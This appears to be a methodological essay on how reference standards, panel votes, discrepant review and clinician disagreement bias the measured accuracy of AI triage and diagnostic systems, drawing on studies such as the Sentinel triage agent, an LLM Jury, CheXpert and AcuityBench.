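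In the Sentinel study, a colleague confirmed about two-thirds of calls for action, so the silent AI does worse than the clinicians. It may match them on emergencies, because only 40 pairs of clinicians agreed on that label. It would do so if the clinicians used "emergency" at least 80 times in their 1,500 ratings. One clinician used it about 40 times and NP2 used it twice, so the other four would need to have used it only 38 times in total, an average of fewer than ten each.

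Unlike plain agreement, kappa is zero for a rater who always gives the same answer, and F1 is zero for one who never reports a positive. But F1 can be well above zero for a rater who always reports a positive. If radiologists report pneumonia on 23% of images, a model that reports it on every image has an F1 of about 0.37 with them, as high as the CheXNet radiologists had with one another.

Like weighted kappa, pairwise agreement ignores the direction of a disagreement. An AI that labeled 10 emergencies as "not an issue" would score the same as one that labeled 10 harmless readings as emergencies. Researchers should at least report agreement separately for the urgent levels and state which rater chose the more urgent level when raters disagreed.

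Even a fair comparison can rank a better rater below a worse one when the clinicians share a mistake. In the earlier example, one patient summary in ten misled every clinician. Two clinicians agree on 82.2% of cases, because they always agree on the misleading summaries. An AI that was always right would agree with each of them on only 80%.

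## When the AI's own answers help to set the standard

The Sentinel clinicians voted without seeing the agent's answers, so helping to set the standard could raise only the clinicians' scores. In other studies, researchers may give the AI a vote, show its answers to the panel, or ask experts to review only the cases on which the AI and a clinician disagree. Each of these choices can raise the AI's score without improving its triage.

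### Incorporation bias

Incorporation bias arises when the result of the test being evaluated (the index test) helps to set the reference standard. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* gives the example of testing whether a hand X-ray predicts which broken fingers will need surgery, with the surgeon's decision treated as the right answer. The surgeon looks at the X-ray before deciding, so the X-ray helps to determine the answer it is tested against.

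In *Assessing risk of bias and applicability*, a chapter of the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane's handbook for reviewers of diagnostic tests, Reitsma, Rutjes and colleagues (2023) treat this as the extreme form of a wider problem. Anyone who knows the index test's result may lean towards it when setting the standard, even if no rule tells them to use it. The risk grows with the amount of judgement involved, so it is high in triage, where the standard is almost entirely judgement.

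Cochrane recommends the QUADAS-2 checklist for assessing risk of bias in accuracy studies. Its users must decide whether the people who set the reference standard worked "without knowledge of the results of the index test". QUADAS-C, an extension for studies that compare several tests, adds a question about whether any of those tests formed part of the standard. If test A was part of the standard and test B was not, A will look better than it is. If both were, the comparison may still be unfair, because one may have had more influence on the standard than the other.

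When researchers compare an AI with clinicians, both are index tests. By the QUADAS-C criterion, the clinicians' score of 81.9% against their own vote therefore also has incorporation bias, which favours the clinicians. A revised checklist, QUADAS-3, appeared in February 2026. The University of Bristol lists the checklist's four areas of possible bias as participants, index test, target condition and analysis.

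Reporting rules are weaker protection. A study that follows STARD 2015, a list of what accuracy studies should report, states whether the people who set the standard knew the index test's results, but it can comply by disclosing that the panel saw them all. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026), a review of AI for dental X-rays, points out that neither STARD 2015 nor its AI version, STARD-AI, requires studies to report whether the labels were independent of the index test.

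### Giving the AI a vote

Suppose an AI replaces Cruz on the panel, so that Allen, Bell and the AI vote on whether each reading needs action. All three are right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The AI now has a panel member's ten-point advantage over Dunn, who is equally accurate but has no vote. The AI agrees with the majority on 84.0% of readings, and Dunn agrees on 73.8%.

The vote can also make an inaccurate AI look better than it is. An AI that is right only 55% of the time would agree with this panel's majority on about 69% of readings, the same rate as Dunn, who is right 80% of the time.

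The Sentinel counts show how much the agent's vote could matter with real clinicians. Suppose the agent had replaced one of the three clinicians on each of the 500 readings. Any of the three could have been replaced, so there are 1,500 possible panels. The two remaining clinicians agreed in 895 of them, the same ones as in the leave-one-out comparison, and the agent matched them in 676.

In the other 605 panels, the two clinicians disagreed. The agent matched one of them in 512, and its vote would have made that level the standard. In the remaining 93, all three answers differed and there would have been no majority. The agent would therefore have matched the standard in 1,188 of 1,407 panels, and the clinician it replaced would have matched it in 938.

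| Who votes | Agent's score | Clinician's score |
|---|---|---|
| Three clinicians | 69.4% | 81.9% (clinicians who vote) |
| Two clinicians and the agent | 84.4% | 66.7% (the clinician who lost the vote) |

Nobody's answers differ between the two rows. The ranking reverses because the vote has changed hands.

As with clinicians, a larger panel reduces the bias, and excluding the AI's vote when scoring the AI removes it. But the AI's vote would still help to set the standard for everyone else. If the AI has an unusual habit, such as treating every fall in oxygen as urgent, clinicians who don't share it score lower. Keeping the AI off the panel is simpler when the study is meant to test it.

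### Language models as the panel

Some researchers go further and let language models do all the scoring, because clinicians are expensive. In *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026) tested a panel of three models, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, called an LLM Jury. It scored 3,334 diagnoses of patients in South African public hospitals. The patients' own doctors made 300 of the diagnoses, and language models, including those on the jury, made the rest.

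Pairs of specialists first discussed each of the 300 cases and agreed on a diagnosis. The researchers gave the jury that diagnosis and the specialists' reasoning as the right answer, so the jury did not diagnose the patients itself. Each model on the jury then rated how well a diagnosis compared with the specialists', from 1 to 5, on four qualities such as accuracy and safety. The final score was the average of the three models' ratings.

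A model that rates diagnoses might favour its own. Rouillard and colleagues compared the ratings that each of three models gave to diagnoses from its own provider with those it gave to diagnoses from other providers, allowing for differences between cases and between models. The estimated differences for all four qualities slightly favoured the model's own provider. The largest was 0.041 points on the five-point scale (95% interval about 0 to 0.082), and even the top of that interval would hardly affect a ranking.

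That is good evidence against favouritism towards a provider. It can't rule out a preference shared by all three models, such as one for the way language models often write up a diagnosis, because that would raise the scores of every provider's models. But the jury was not generally lenient. Its average ratings ranged from 2.5 to 3.3 depending on the model and the quality being rated, compared with 3.0 to 3.7 for the clinicians.

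The three models also made many of the same mistakes. Rouillard and colleagues counted an error as severe when a model rated a diagnosis at least three points safer than specialists who had judged it dangerous. At least one model made such an error on eight diagnoses, and most of the jury made one on five of these. Averaging therefore helped little. The jury's error rate was 4.2%, compared with 3.2% for o3 alone. A second set of human panels had a rate of 16.7%, but they rated only 30 diagnoses in total, so that figure is very uncertain.

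The study supports using models to compare an answer with one that clinicians have already given. Triage researchers rarely need help with that, because comparing two triage levels is easy. Models would save them money only by choosing the levels themselves, which would leave no clinician's answer to check the models against. The LLM Jury results don't show that this would work.

### Showing the panel the AI's answer

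An AI without a vote can still influence the people who have one. Suppose Allen sets the standard alone for cases with two possible answers, and he and the AI are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. If he works without seeing the AI's answers, they agree on 68% of cases. If he sees the AI's answer first and switches to it in a quarter of the cases where he would have disagreed, agreement rises to 76%. Half of his switches correct a mistake and half introduce one, so he is still right 80% of the time. The AI's score rises by eight points although neither its triage nor Allen's has improved.

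Showing people the AI's answer can also change how carefully they look for disease. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes how readers may search the reference images more carefully when the index test is positive. Disease that the index test missed then gets a less careful search, so some of the test's misses are never counted.

Both risks apply to *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening*, the Taiwanese field trial in which specialists could see the AI's classification. Staff without specialist training photographed the mouths of 602 people. The AI marked each finding green for no action, yellow for follow-up or red for specialist referral. Three oral and maxillofacial specialists then each reviewed all 4,283 usable photographs separately, judged whether the AI's colours were appropriate and looked for anything it had missed. They settled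 disagreements at a meeting.

The AI marked 68 lesions red, and the specialists confirmed 12 of them. The specialists also found four high-risk lesions that the AI had not marked red, two of which it had not detected at all. Its sensitivity was therefore 75% (12 of 16), and its positive predictive value was 17.6% (12 of 68).

The specialists clearly did not just accept the AI's answers. Before the meeting, they had all agreed on 22 of the red lesions and confirmed 10 of them. They confirmed only two of the other 46 after discussion. It is harder to tell whether they overlooked lesions that the AI had not marked. There were so few high-risk lesions that if specialists who had not seen the AI's answers had found four more that it missed, its sensitivity would have fallen to 60% (12 of 20).

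The specialists also agreed with one another on 97.5% of lesions before the meeting. This is less reassuring than it would normally be, because all three had seen the same colours, which could have drawn them towards the same answers.

The researchers acknowledge that the design may have introduced review or incorporation bias and overestimated agreement with the AI, and they call for future studies with blinded assessment. They chose the open design because it reflected how the screening service would work. That makes sense for testing whether specialists will accept the AI's suggestions in practice, but it is a poor way to measure accuracy.

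Blinding would have added little work, because the specialists examined every photograph anyway. Blinding is also easier to justify for an AI than for many medical tests. Reitsma and colleagues describe a study of MRI scans for multiple sclerosis in which the expert panel saw the MRI results when it made the final diagnosis. Hiding the scans would have protected the study from bias but also deprived the panel of evidence about the patient. A panel loses no evidence when an AI's triage level is hidden, because the AI worked it out from records the panel can read.

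The AI might notice something in the records that the panel overlooked. Researchers can allow for this by recording each clinician's blind rating, then showing the clinician the AI's answer and recording any change. The blind ratings serve as the reference standard. The changes show how much the AI influenced the clinicians, and researchers can check whether the changed ratings were better.

### Reviewing only the disagreements

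Expert time is scarce, so researchers often have one clinician rate every case and ask a senior colleague to settle only the cases where the clinician and the AI disagree. This method, called discrepant review, leaves the cases where they agree unchecked.

Suppose Allen and the AI each rate 1,000 readings as needing action or not. Each is right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and a flawless adjudicator reviews every disagreement.

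| | Readings | Adjudicator reviews them | AI is right | AI counts as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | No | 640 | 640 |
| Only the AI right | 160 | Yes | 160 | 160 |
| Only Allen right | 160 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 40 | No | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 320 | 800 | 840 |

The AI scores 84%, although it is right 80% of the time. The extra four points come from the 40 readings that both raters got wrong, because nobody reviews them. With a flawless adjudicator, the AI's score equals its true accuracy plus the share of cases that both raters get wrong. If one patient summary in ten misleads everyone, as in the earlier example, that share is about 11%, and an AI that is right 80% of the time scores 91%.

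The AI got the same 84% when it was one of the voters, and for the same reason. Discrepant review is a majority vote among the clinician, the AI and the adjudicator, except that the adjudicator votes only to break a tie. The AI's answer is therefore part of the standard whenever it agrees with the clinician. A better adjudicator doesn't help. Even if the adjudicator tossed a coin, half of the 320 disputed readings would go the AI's way and it would still score 84%.

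The method is much better at comparing the two raters than at measuring either one's accuracy. If the adjudicator is flawless, both scores rise by the same amount, because the method counts a wrong answer as correct when both raters give it. If the AI were right 90% of the time and Allen 80%, and they gave the same wrong answer in 2% of cases, they would score 92% and 82%, and the ten-point difference would be correct. A fallible adjudicator would make the difference look smaller.

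*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, the Thai screening study, gives a rare measurement of the effect. Retina specialists set the reference standard but did not grade all 25,326 images. If the algorithm and the local grader agreed on an image, the researchers accepted their grade. The specialists reviewed the images on which the two disagreed and at least one had graded the disease as moderate or worse.

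To check how much this mattered, the researchers gave the specialists a random 5% of the agreed images, 1,250 in all. The specialists accepted the shared grade for moderate or worse disease 96.2% of the time. The researchers used that result to estimate what the scores would have been if the specialists had reviewed every image.

| Moderate or worse disease | Agreed grades accepted as true | Estimate if specialists had reviewed every image |
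|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's sensitivity | 96.8% | 86.2% |
| Local graders' sensitivity | 73.4% | 61.1% |
| Algorithm's specificity | 95.6% | 93.4% |
| Local graders' specificity | 98.0% | 95.9% |

A 3.8% error rate in the agreed grades lowered the algorithm's estimated sensitivity by more than ten points. Most images were healthy and had agreed grades, so even a low error rate in that large group can mean many missed cases of disease compared with the number already found. The algorithm's lead over the graders grew from 23 points to 25. The abstract gives only the higher, unadjusted scores.

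*Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department* (Alomari, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) used discrepant review without this check. At a hospital in Riyadh, emergency physicians triaged 138 patients on a five-level scale. A research assistant then gave ChatGPT a short description of each patient. When ChatGPT and the physician chose different levels, a consultant reviewed the patient's information without seeing either answer.

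ChatGPT and the physicians agreed in 85.6% of cases. Of the 21 cases that went to the consultant, ChatGPT matched the consultant on nine (42.9%), which the researchers report as its accuracy. That figure understates ChatGPT's overall triage accuracy, because ChatGPT and the physicians had disagreed on almost all of the cases the consultant saw, so at least one of them had to be wrong. If two raters disagree on every case, their scores against the same standard can't add up to more than 100%.

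Accepting the agreed levels as correct would give the opposite impression. ChatGPT would match the standard on 127 of the 139 cases in the published tables (91%), and the physicians would match it on 131 (94%). Neither pair of figures shows how often ChatGPT was right, because the consultant never saw 118 of the cases. ChatGPT's agreement with the consultant across all 139 could be anywhere from 6% to 91%.

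There is some reason to doubt the agreed levels. When the consultant disagreed with a physician, the consultant usually chose a less urgent level, as with five of the ten patients whom physicians had put at level 2. If physicians and ChatGPT both tended to rate patients too urgently, many of the unreviewed levels could also be too urgent. Alomari and colleagues suggest that shared biases may explain why ChatGPT agreed so much better with the physicians than with the consultant. But the design would have produced a similar gap anyway, because the consultant judged the disagreements.

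Other fields use discrepant review too. Ong and colleagues reviewed approved AI products for eye images and found that some studies with a single human grader further reviewed only the cases where the AI and the grader disagreed. They recommend an unbiased process for settling disputes.

Reviewing disagreements is still an efficient way to find mistakes. Rouillard and colleagues chose 54% of their 300 cases because every AI model's diagnosis had scored badly against the treating doctor's. The specialists rejected the treating doctor's diagnosis in 137 of the 300. This shows that AI disagreement can point experts to cases worth another look, but because so many cases were chosen for disagreement, it doesn't show that the hospitals' doctors are mistaken 46% of the time.

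The remedy is to review a random sample of the agreed cases as well, as the Thai researchers did, and scale up the result. In the example with 1,000 readings, an adjudicator who reviewed 68 of the 680 agreed readings would expect to find four shared errors, which implies 40 in total. The estimate would be rough, because four errors in 68 are compatible with a total of about 10 to 100. A study with few cases therefore needs to check a larger share of its agreed cases.

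### The review of Sentinel's over-triage

Sentinel's published scores use the clinicians' blind votes, so they don't have these problems. But Kim and colleagues also argue that the agent was often right when it disagreed with the vote, and their evidence comes from a selective review in which the reviewers could see the agent's answers.

The agent rated 105 readings higher than the majority vote and 38 lower. Kim and colleagues asked two physicians to re-rate the 17 readings that the agent had placed at least two levels above the majority vote. The physicians first worked separately, then agreed on a final answer. They could see the patient's records, the original clinicians' ratings, and the agent's full reasoning with the data it cited.

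| New rating | Kim and colleagues' label | First physician | Second physician | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least as high as the agent's | Justified | 7 | 11 | 11 |
| Higher than the majority's but lower than the agent's | Debatable | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Same as the majority's | True over-triage | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Kim and colleagues combine the justified and debatable cases and report that none of the 17 was true over-triage. But the physicians still thought the agent's level was too high in the six debatable cases, so the agent over-triaged 6 of the 17 (35%) if their final ratings are the standard. The first physician, working alone, thought it had over-triaged 10.

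The review does give some reason to think the majority had missed things. The majority had voted "not an issue" on nine of the 17 readings, but neither physician chose that level for any of the 17. One case concerned an 87-year-old woman who had left hospital the day before. Her weight had risen from 67–69 kg to 72 kg in about two days, which suggests fluid retention. The majority had voted "not an issue" and the agent had chosen "urgent". One physician agreed with the agent and the other chose "emergency". Clinicians who spent a median of 7 to 28 seconds on a reading could easily have overlooked her discharge date.

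But the physicians read the agent's argument for urgency before they gave their own ratings. In the woman's case it may have alerted them to a real danger, and in others it may simply have persuaded them. A blind review could have distinguished these effects. If physicians who saw only the records had also called her reading urgent, their agreement could not have come from the agent's reasoning.

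The choice of cases for review also favoured the agent. Kim and colleagues explain that one-level differences were within the normal range of disagreement between clinicians, and that they wanted to review the cases where a mistake by the agent would have the most serious consequences. The second reason is a stronger argument for reviewing under-triage than over-triage, since elsewhere in the paper they call the consequences of under-triage "irreversible" and those of over-triage "manageable". Yet nobody reviewed any of the 38 readings that the agent had rated too low, including 12 for which the majority wanted action within a day and the agent did not.

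Applying the rule of two levels or more in both directions would have added very little work. The agent was two or more levels away from the vote on 19 readings, of which 17 were over-triage and only two were under-triage.

A review that covers only an AI's apparent false alarms can't lower its score, because each one either stays a false alarm or, if the reviewer sides with the AI, becomes a correct alert. All 17 readings were among the agent's 52 false alarms, and the physicians' final ratings would turn between 11 and 17 of them into correct alerts, depending on the levels the physicians chose in the debatable cases.

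| | Published score | With the physicians' final ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 88.5% | 89.6% to 90.1% |
| Specificity | 85.7% | 88.4% to 89.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.9% | 71.5% to 75.7% |

Kim and colleagues did not revise their published scores in this way, but the table shows that such a review can only raise them. The scores could fall only if someone also checked readings on which the agent and the majority agreed. Both had classified 311 readings as needing no action within a day. If reviewers had found that 10 of these did need action, sensitivity would have dropped from 88.5% to 80.7%.

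Chance would probably have moved the new ratings towards the agent's even without its influence. The 17 readings are the ones on which the majority was furthest below the agent, so they are likely to include some that the original clinicians had rated unusually low. Clinicians in this study repeated their own rating only about three-quarters of the time, so new ratings of those readings would tend to be higher. For the same reason, rating the under-triage cases again would probably have moved some ratings down, also towards the agent's. Separating this effect from real mistakes by the majority would have required the physicians to rate some ordinary readings as well.

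Kim and colleagues also had two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, sort all 105 over-triage cases by the reason for the agent's concern. The most common reasons were large swings in blood pressure (25 cases) and a trend that worsened over several days (20). In about 15 cases, the reason was that a medically complex patient had gone weeks without contact. The agent's instructions told it not to raise a case's urgency for lack of recent contact alone. The models did not judge whether the agent was right, but Sentinel runs on Claude Opus 4.6, so one of the two models was describing its own decisions.

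A fairer review would have mixed these cases with others and hidden the agent's answers and the original votes from the physicians. At 28 seconds per reading, the slowest clinician's median, each physician could have rated all 143 disagreements in about 67 minutes and 100 randomly chosen agreements in another 47.

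## Cases on which clinicians disagree

The Sentinel study took the majority vote as the correct answer for the 253 readings that split two to one, counted them the same as unanimous readings, and excluded the 33 three-way splits. The agent's score depends heavily on how researchers treat these contested readings.

### What a single label leaves out

If two clinicians think a reading can wait and the third wants action within a day, the reference standard is "can wait", the same as if all three had agreed. Suppose every possible split of opinion among all clinicians is equally likely beforehand. After a two-to-one vote, the chance that most clinicians would side with the dissenter is then 5 in 16 (31%). After a unanimous vote, the chance that most would disagree with the panel is 1 in 16 (6%). A different starting assumption would change both figures, but a two-to-one vote would still be the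 weaker evidence.

The majority vote also leaves out the dissenter's rating. The agent placed 17 Sentinel readings at least two levels above the majority, but Kim and colleagues report that only 6 of these were at least two levels above every clinician's rating. On the other 11, one of the three clinicians had therefore chosen a level within one step of the agent's.

In *An artificial intelligence model of whole-slide pathology specimens*, six dermatopathologists classified skin lesions as either a cancer or a common wart. The researchers left lesions with a three-to-three vote out of the accuracy figures for each diagnosis because there was no majority. Excluding them is reasonable, but they are probably the lesions a doctor would most want help with. Leave-one-out scoring has the same drawback.

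### Experts and coin-flippers

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, offer a simple model of what contested cases do to a score. They write p_d for the probability that an expert chooses the label that most experts choose. If three of five doctors report a finding, they estimate p_d for that case as 0.6. An expert scored against the majority label on N such cases then behaves like a biased coin:

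expected accuracy = p_d

standard error = √(p_d(1 − p_d) / N)

When p_d is 0.9, an expert has a 99% chance of scoring at least 80% on 100 cases. When p_d is 0.6, the chance is about 1 in 60,000. Random guessing on yes-or-no questions has an expected score of 50%, so the expert's expected lead over guessing is 40 points when p_d is 0.9, 10 points when it is 0.6, and zero when it is 0.5. With four triage levels, random guessing has an expected score of 25%, and an expert's expected score can fall to the same level if clinicians' votes are spread evenly across the four levels.

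An expert can be much more accurate than a novice on contested cases and still score low against the majority vote. Suppose a contested case has a right answer, and the majority finds it 60% of the time. By the formula for outside raters used earlier, an expert who is right 95% of the time would match the majority on 59% of such cases, and a novice who is right 60% of the time would match it on 52%. A 35-point difference in accuracy would produce only a 7-point difference in score. If the majority were right 95% of the time, they would score 90.5% and 59%.

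Rare findings make scores look worse still. If m is the share of cases that the majority calls positive, the model gives:

expected precision = m·p_d / (m·p_d + (1 − m)(1 − p_d))

Of the 467 Sentinel readings, 5.1% were emergencies by majority vote. If a clinician agreed with the majority on 90% of emergencies and 90% of harmless readings, the majority would confirm only about a third of their emergency calls (their precision, or positive predictive value), compared with 41% for the agent. The estimate for clinicians is probably too low, because few would call one harmless reading in ten an emergency.

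### Chest X-rays by level of agreement

Elangovan and colleagues tested the model on the 500 chest X-rays of the CheXpert test set, where three radiologists can be scored against the majority vote of five others. They added four AI models, including Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1, and sorted the X-rays by how many of the five radiologists had agreed. The table gives the results for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers.

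| Radiologists who agreed | X-rays | F1: radiologists | F1: Gemini 3 | F1: GPT-5.1 | Accuracy: radiologists | Accuracy: Gemini 3 | Accuracy: GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 98% | 72% | 72% |
| 4 of 5 | 105 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 67% | 62% | 60% |

On X-rays where all five radiologists agreed, the three outside radiologists did much better than the AI models. Where only three agreed, the outside radiologists' F1 fell to 0.72, while the four models averaged about 0.76. In a study made up mostly of contested X-rays, the models could have appeared to detect devices as well as radiologists do.

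The reversal is weakly supported. It comes from 50 X-rays, and the radiologists still had higher accuracy than both models in the table. F1 also tends to be higher for raters who report devices more often. The majority reported a device on 29 of the 50 images, so a rater who reported one on every image would have an F1 of 0.73 and also beat the radiologists. The narrowing is much better supported, because the accuracy gap falls from 26 points to between 5 and 7.

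Elangovan and colleagues also give the example of an enlarged heart. Over all 500 X-rays, Gemini 3 had an F1 of 0.66 and the radiologists 0.68. On the unanimous X-rays, the scores were 0.35 and 0.70, which they take as the truer picture. But only 6 of those 162 X-rays were positive. The published scores imply that Gemini 3 found four of the six and wrongly flagged 13 others, so one more or one fewer hit would change its F1 a lot. Looking only at unanimous cases would also leave out 145 of the 151 X-rays that the majority called positive.

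They also reanalysed about 200,000 mammograms, each read by two doctors, with a third opinion if the two disagreed. No separate doctor was available for comparison, so they simulated one by drawing at random from the labels that had set the standard. When both doctors agreed, the simulated doctor automatically scored 100%, so its large lead over the AI on those mammograms is partly due to the part-whole effect.

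Cases on which clinicians disagree can also change which AI model looks better. Gemini 2.5 Pro looked better than Gemini 3 on the X-rays where three of five radiologists agreed, but worse on those where all five agreed.

Rikhye (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, shows that dermatologists can keep a lead over the AI even when the reference panel disagrees. The study counted a rater as correct if the panel's leading diagnosis was among the rater's first three. In one group of patients, dermatologists led the AI by 10 points when the panel of three was unanimous, tied with it when two agreed, and trailed by about a point when all three differed. In the other group, their lead fell from 23 points when the panel was unanimous to 11 when two agreed, and stayed there when all three differed.

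### Why small panels look too sure

The model needs the true share of experts who would choose the majority label, but researchers see only the votes of a few. The observed share is too high, because whichever label happens to get more votes becomes the majority. Suppose five raters flip fair coins. They split three to two 62.5% of the time, four to one 31.25% of the time, and agree completely 6.25% of the time. The average majority share is:

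0.625 × 0.6 + 0.3125 × 0.8 + 0.0625 × 1 = 68.75%

For a panel of five coin-flippers, the model would predict that a sixth matches the majority 69% of the time, but the true rate is 50%. This is the part-whole effect again, because the average share of a panel that votes with the majority equals its members' average rate of agreement with a majority vote that includes their own votes.

The observed share also exaggerates the difference between clear and contested cases. The third column below shows what would happen if every case were equally hard and each rater independently picked the usual answer 80% of the time. The last two columns show what the three outside radiologists did on atelectasis (partial lung collapse) and on support devices.

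| Vote of the five | Model's prediction | Outsider, if every case is 80% | Radiologists on atelectasis | Radiologists on support devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 97% | 80% | 91% | 98% |
| 4 to 1 | 80% | 79% | 73% | 90% |
| 3 to 2 | 60% | 68% | 60% | 67% |

Elangovan and colleagues use 97% for unanimous votes, which corrects for a small part of the problem. The prediction is still too high for atelectasis. The five radiologists matched their own majority on 84% of those X-rays, and the three outsiders matched it on 78%. On support devices the outsiders did better than predicted, probably because they were more skilled or careful at spotting devices than some of the five. The model's broad claim still holds, because radiologists' scores fell steeply as agreement fell on every finding described here. The exact value of p_d for any one case is much less reliable, and Elangovan and colleagues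 acknowledge that it improves with more opinions.

They also argue that the expected accuracy of any classifier, human or machine, follows p_d. That is too strong, because a rater who always gives the most common opinion can beat it. Suppose 60% of clinicians would say a given kind of reading can wait. A panel of five will vote that way 68% of the time. An AI that always answers "can wait" therefore matches the panel 68% of the time, while a typical outside clinician matches it only 54% of the time. The AI's 14-point lead comes from its consistency, not from better judgement about any patient.

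### The agent on unanimous and split readings

The agent matched 82% of the unanimous readings (176 of 214) and 58% of the two-to-one readings (148 of 253). Its overall rate of 69.4% is a weighted average of the two, so the same agent would have scored lower in a study with a larger share of two-to-one readings.

The p_d model predicts that a clinician would match the panel's majority on 100% of the unanimous readings and 67% of the split ones. These predictions can't both be right. Suppose four similar clinicians rate a reading, and three agree while one differs. If we pick one of the four at random as the outsider and treat the other three as the panel, we have a one in four chance of picking the dissenter, which leaves a unanimous panel. Otherwise the panel splits two to one and the outsider agrees with its majority. So for every unanimous reading on which an outsider disagrees, we should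 expect three split readings on which the outsider matches the majority.

An outside clinician who matched 67% of the 253 split readings (about 169) should therefore disagree with about 56 of the unanimous ones and match only 74% of them. Unanimity among three clinicians is thus much weaker evidence than it sounds. The agent matched 148 split readings. A clinician who did the same would be expected to disagree with 49 unanimous ones, but the agent disagreed with 38.

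The agent's total matches with individual clinicians imply that it agreed with the dissenting clinician on at least 75 of the 105 split readings where it disagreed with the majority. It therefore chose the same level as at least one of the three clinicians on at least 88% of all split readings.

### Separating clear cases from ambiguous ones

Researchers can decide in advance which cases have a clear answer. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 914 cases from five public sources, including Reddit posts, patients' messages and written vignettes. Some of the vignettes come from a test of ChatGPT Health whose answer key sometimes accepts two levels of urgency. The four levels are monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to an emergency department now.

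The researchers kept the original labels for 247 cases. For each of the other 667, five emergency physicians from a group of 20 gave separate ratings. Physicians could say when they thought two neighbouring levels were both reasonable. For each case, the researchers squared the number of levels between each pair of physicians' choices and averaged the results. They counted a case as ambiguous if its average was above 0.75. This gave 217 ambiguous cases and 450 on which the physicians broadly agreed. The 450 and the 247 with original labels made up the 697 "consensus" cases. Krippendorff's alpha among the physicians was 0.86 on the 450 cases and 0.04 on the ambiguous ones, barely better than chance.

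This rule measures how far apart the votes are, not how many physicians dissent. If four physicians choose home monitoring and one wants the patient seen within 48 hours, the average is 1.6 and the case is ambiguous. If three choose "within 48 hours" and two choose "emergency department now", the average is 0.6, so the case counts as consensus, with "within 48 hours" as the only correct answer. Many clinicians would consider the second split more important.

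The researchers tested 12 language models in April 2026. When they asked the models directly for a level, accuracy on the 527 consensus cases with a single correct level ranged from 53.3% for Llama 3.3 70B to 85.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. When the models answered in ordinary conversation and another model judged how urgent the advice sounded, all 12 under-triaged more often. Claude Opus 4.7 under-triaged about 7% of cases when asked directly and 25% in conversation.

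On the other 170 consensus cases, either of two neighbouring levels counted as correct, and the models scored between 74.1% and 91.2%. A model can do well on these cases without much judgement. One that always answered "within 24 to 48 hours" would be right on 139 of the 170 (82%), but on 15% of the cases with one correct level. Llama 3.3 70B behaved somewhat like this, scoring 83% on the two-answer cases overall but 13% on those where the acceptable answers were home monitoring and seeing a doctor within weeks.

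The ambiguous cases had no correct answer, so the researchers asked each model five times and compared the distribution of its answers with the distribution of the physicians' votes. One measure was the Wasserstein distance, the average number of levels by which one set of answers must move to match the other. The models' distances from the physicians ranged from 0.82 to 0.96 levels. Qwen 2.5 7B, the third-worst model on the clear cases, tied for the smallest distance, while Claude Opus 4.7, the best on the clear cases, ranked eighth.

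A model that gives the same answer every time can't reproduce a split among physicians. If two physicians choose "within weeks", one chooses "within 48 hours" and two choose the emergency department, a model that always chose "within 48 hours" would be 0.8 levels away on average, about as far as the best models in the study. An inconsistent model can score well on such cases because its answers vary, though a patient wouldn't want that inconsistency.

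Pooling the answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced the distance to 0.74. But in 91% of the ambiguous cases, which had divided the physicians, more than half of the pooled answers fell on the same level. The pooled answers also leaned towards greater urgency than the physicians' votes.

The researchers also asked an emergency physician from outside the panel to settle 20 of the most disputed cases. The physician chose the panel's median level in only 6. GPT-5.4, which had seen the panel's votes, matched the physician's level in 10. In one case, a person had unequal pupils after a head injury. The physician and the model agreed that the decision depended on whether the difference was new, but the physician chose the emergency department and the model chose home monitoring. Another vote could not have established whether the difference was new, though a phone call to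 the patient might have.

### Scoring against the spread of opinion

In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) studied skin conditions, where each dermatologist may list several possible diagnoses. The usual single label discards both the uncertainty within each list and the disagreement between dermatologists. They instead treated the opinions as evidence about how probable each condition is, generated many plausible sets of probabilities, scored the AI against each set, and averaged the scores. They found that ignoring the uncertainty made AI systems look better than they were, and so understated the risk of relying on them.

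The two-to-one vote from the start of this section shows why. Under the same assumption, most clinicians would side with the panel's majority in about 69% of the plausible sets, so an AI that agreed with the majority would get 0.69 of a point instead of a full point. If the vote were unanimous, it would get 0.94.

A simpler version gives the AI credit equal to the share of clinicians who chose its level. For Sentinel, this partial credit is the same as average pairwise agreement. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) describes similar "soft" versions of standard measures, including the area under the curve, in which a case can count as partly positive. The table shows the results of applying the remedies to the agent's unchanged answers.

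| What counts as correct | Readings | Agent's score | Random guessing | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The majority's level | 467 | 69.4% | 25% | 100% |
| The same, unanimous readings only | 214 | 82.2% | 25% | 100% |
| The same, two-to-one readings only | 253 | 58.5% | 25% | 100% |
| Any level that a clinician chose | 500 | 86.4% | 41% | 100% |
| Partial credit for the share of clinicians matched | 500 | 62.1% | 25% | 78.7% |

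Counting any level that a clinician chose as correct gives the highest score and is the easiest rule to abuse. One careless vote widens the range of acceptable answers, and the accuracy of random guessing rises from 25% to 41%. The rule is safer when physicians explicitly say that two levels are reasonable, as in Linzmayer and colleagues' benchmark, because the range then reflects a judgement about the patient instead of who happened to be on the panel.

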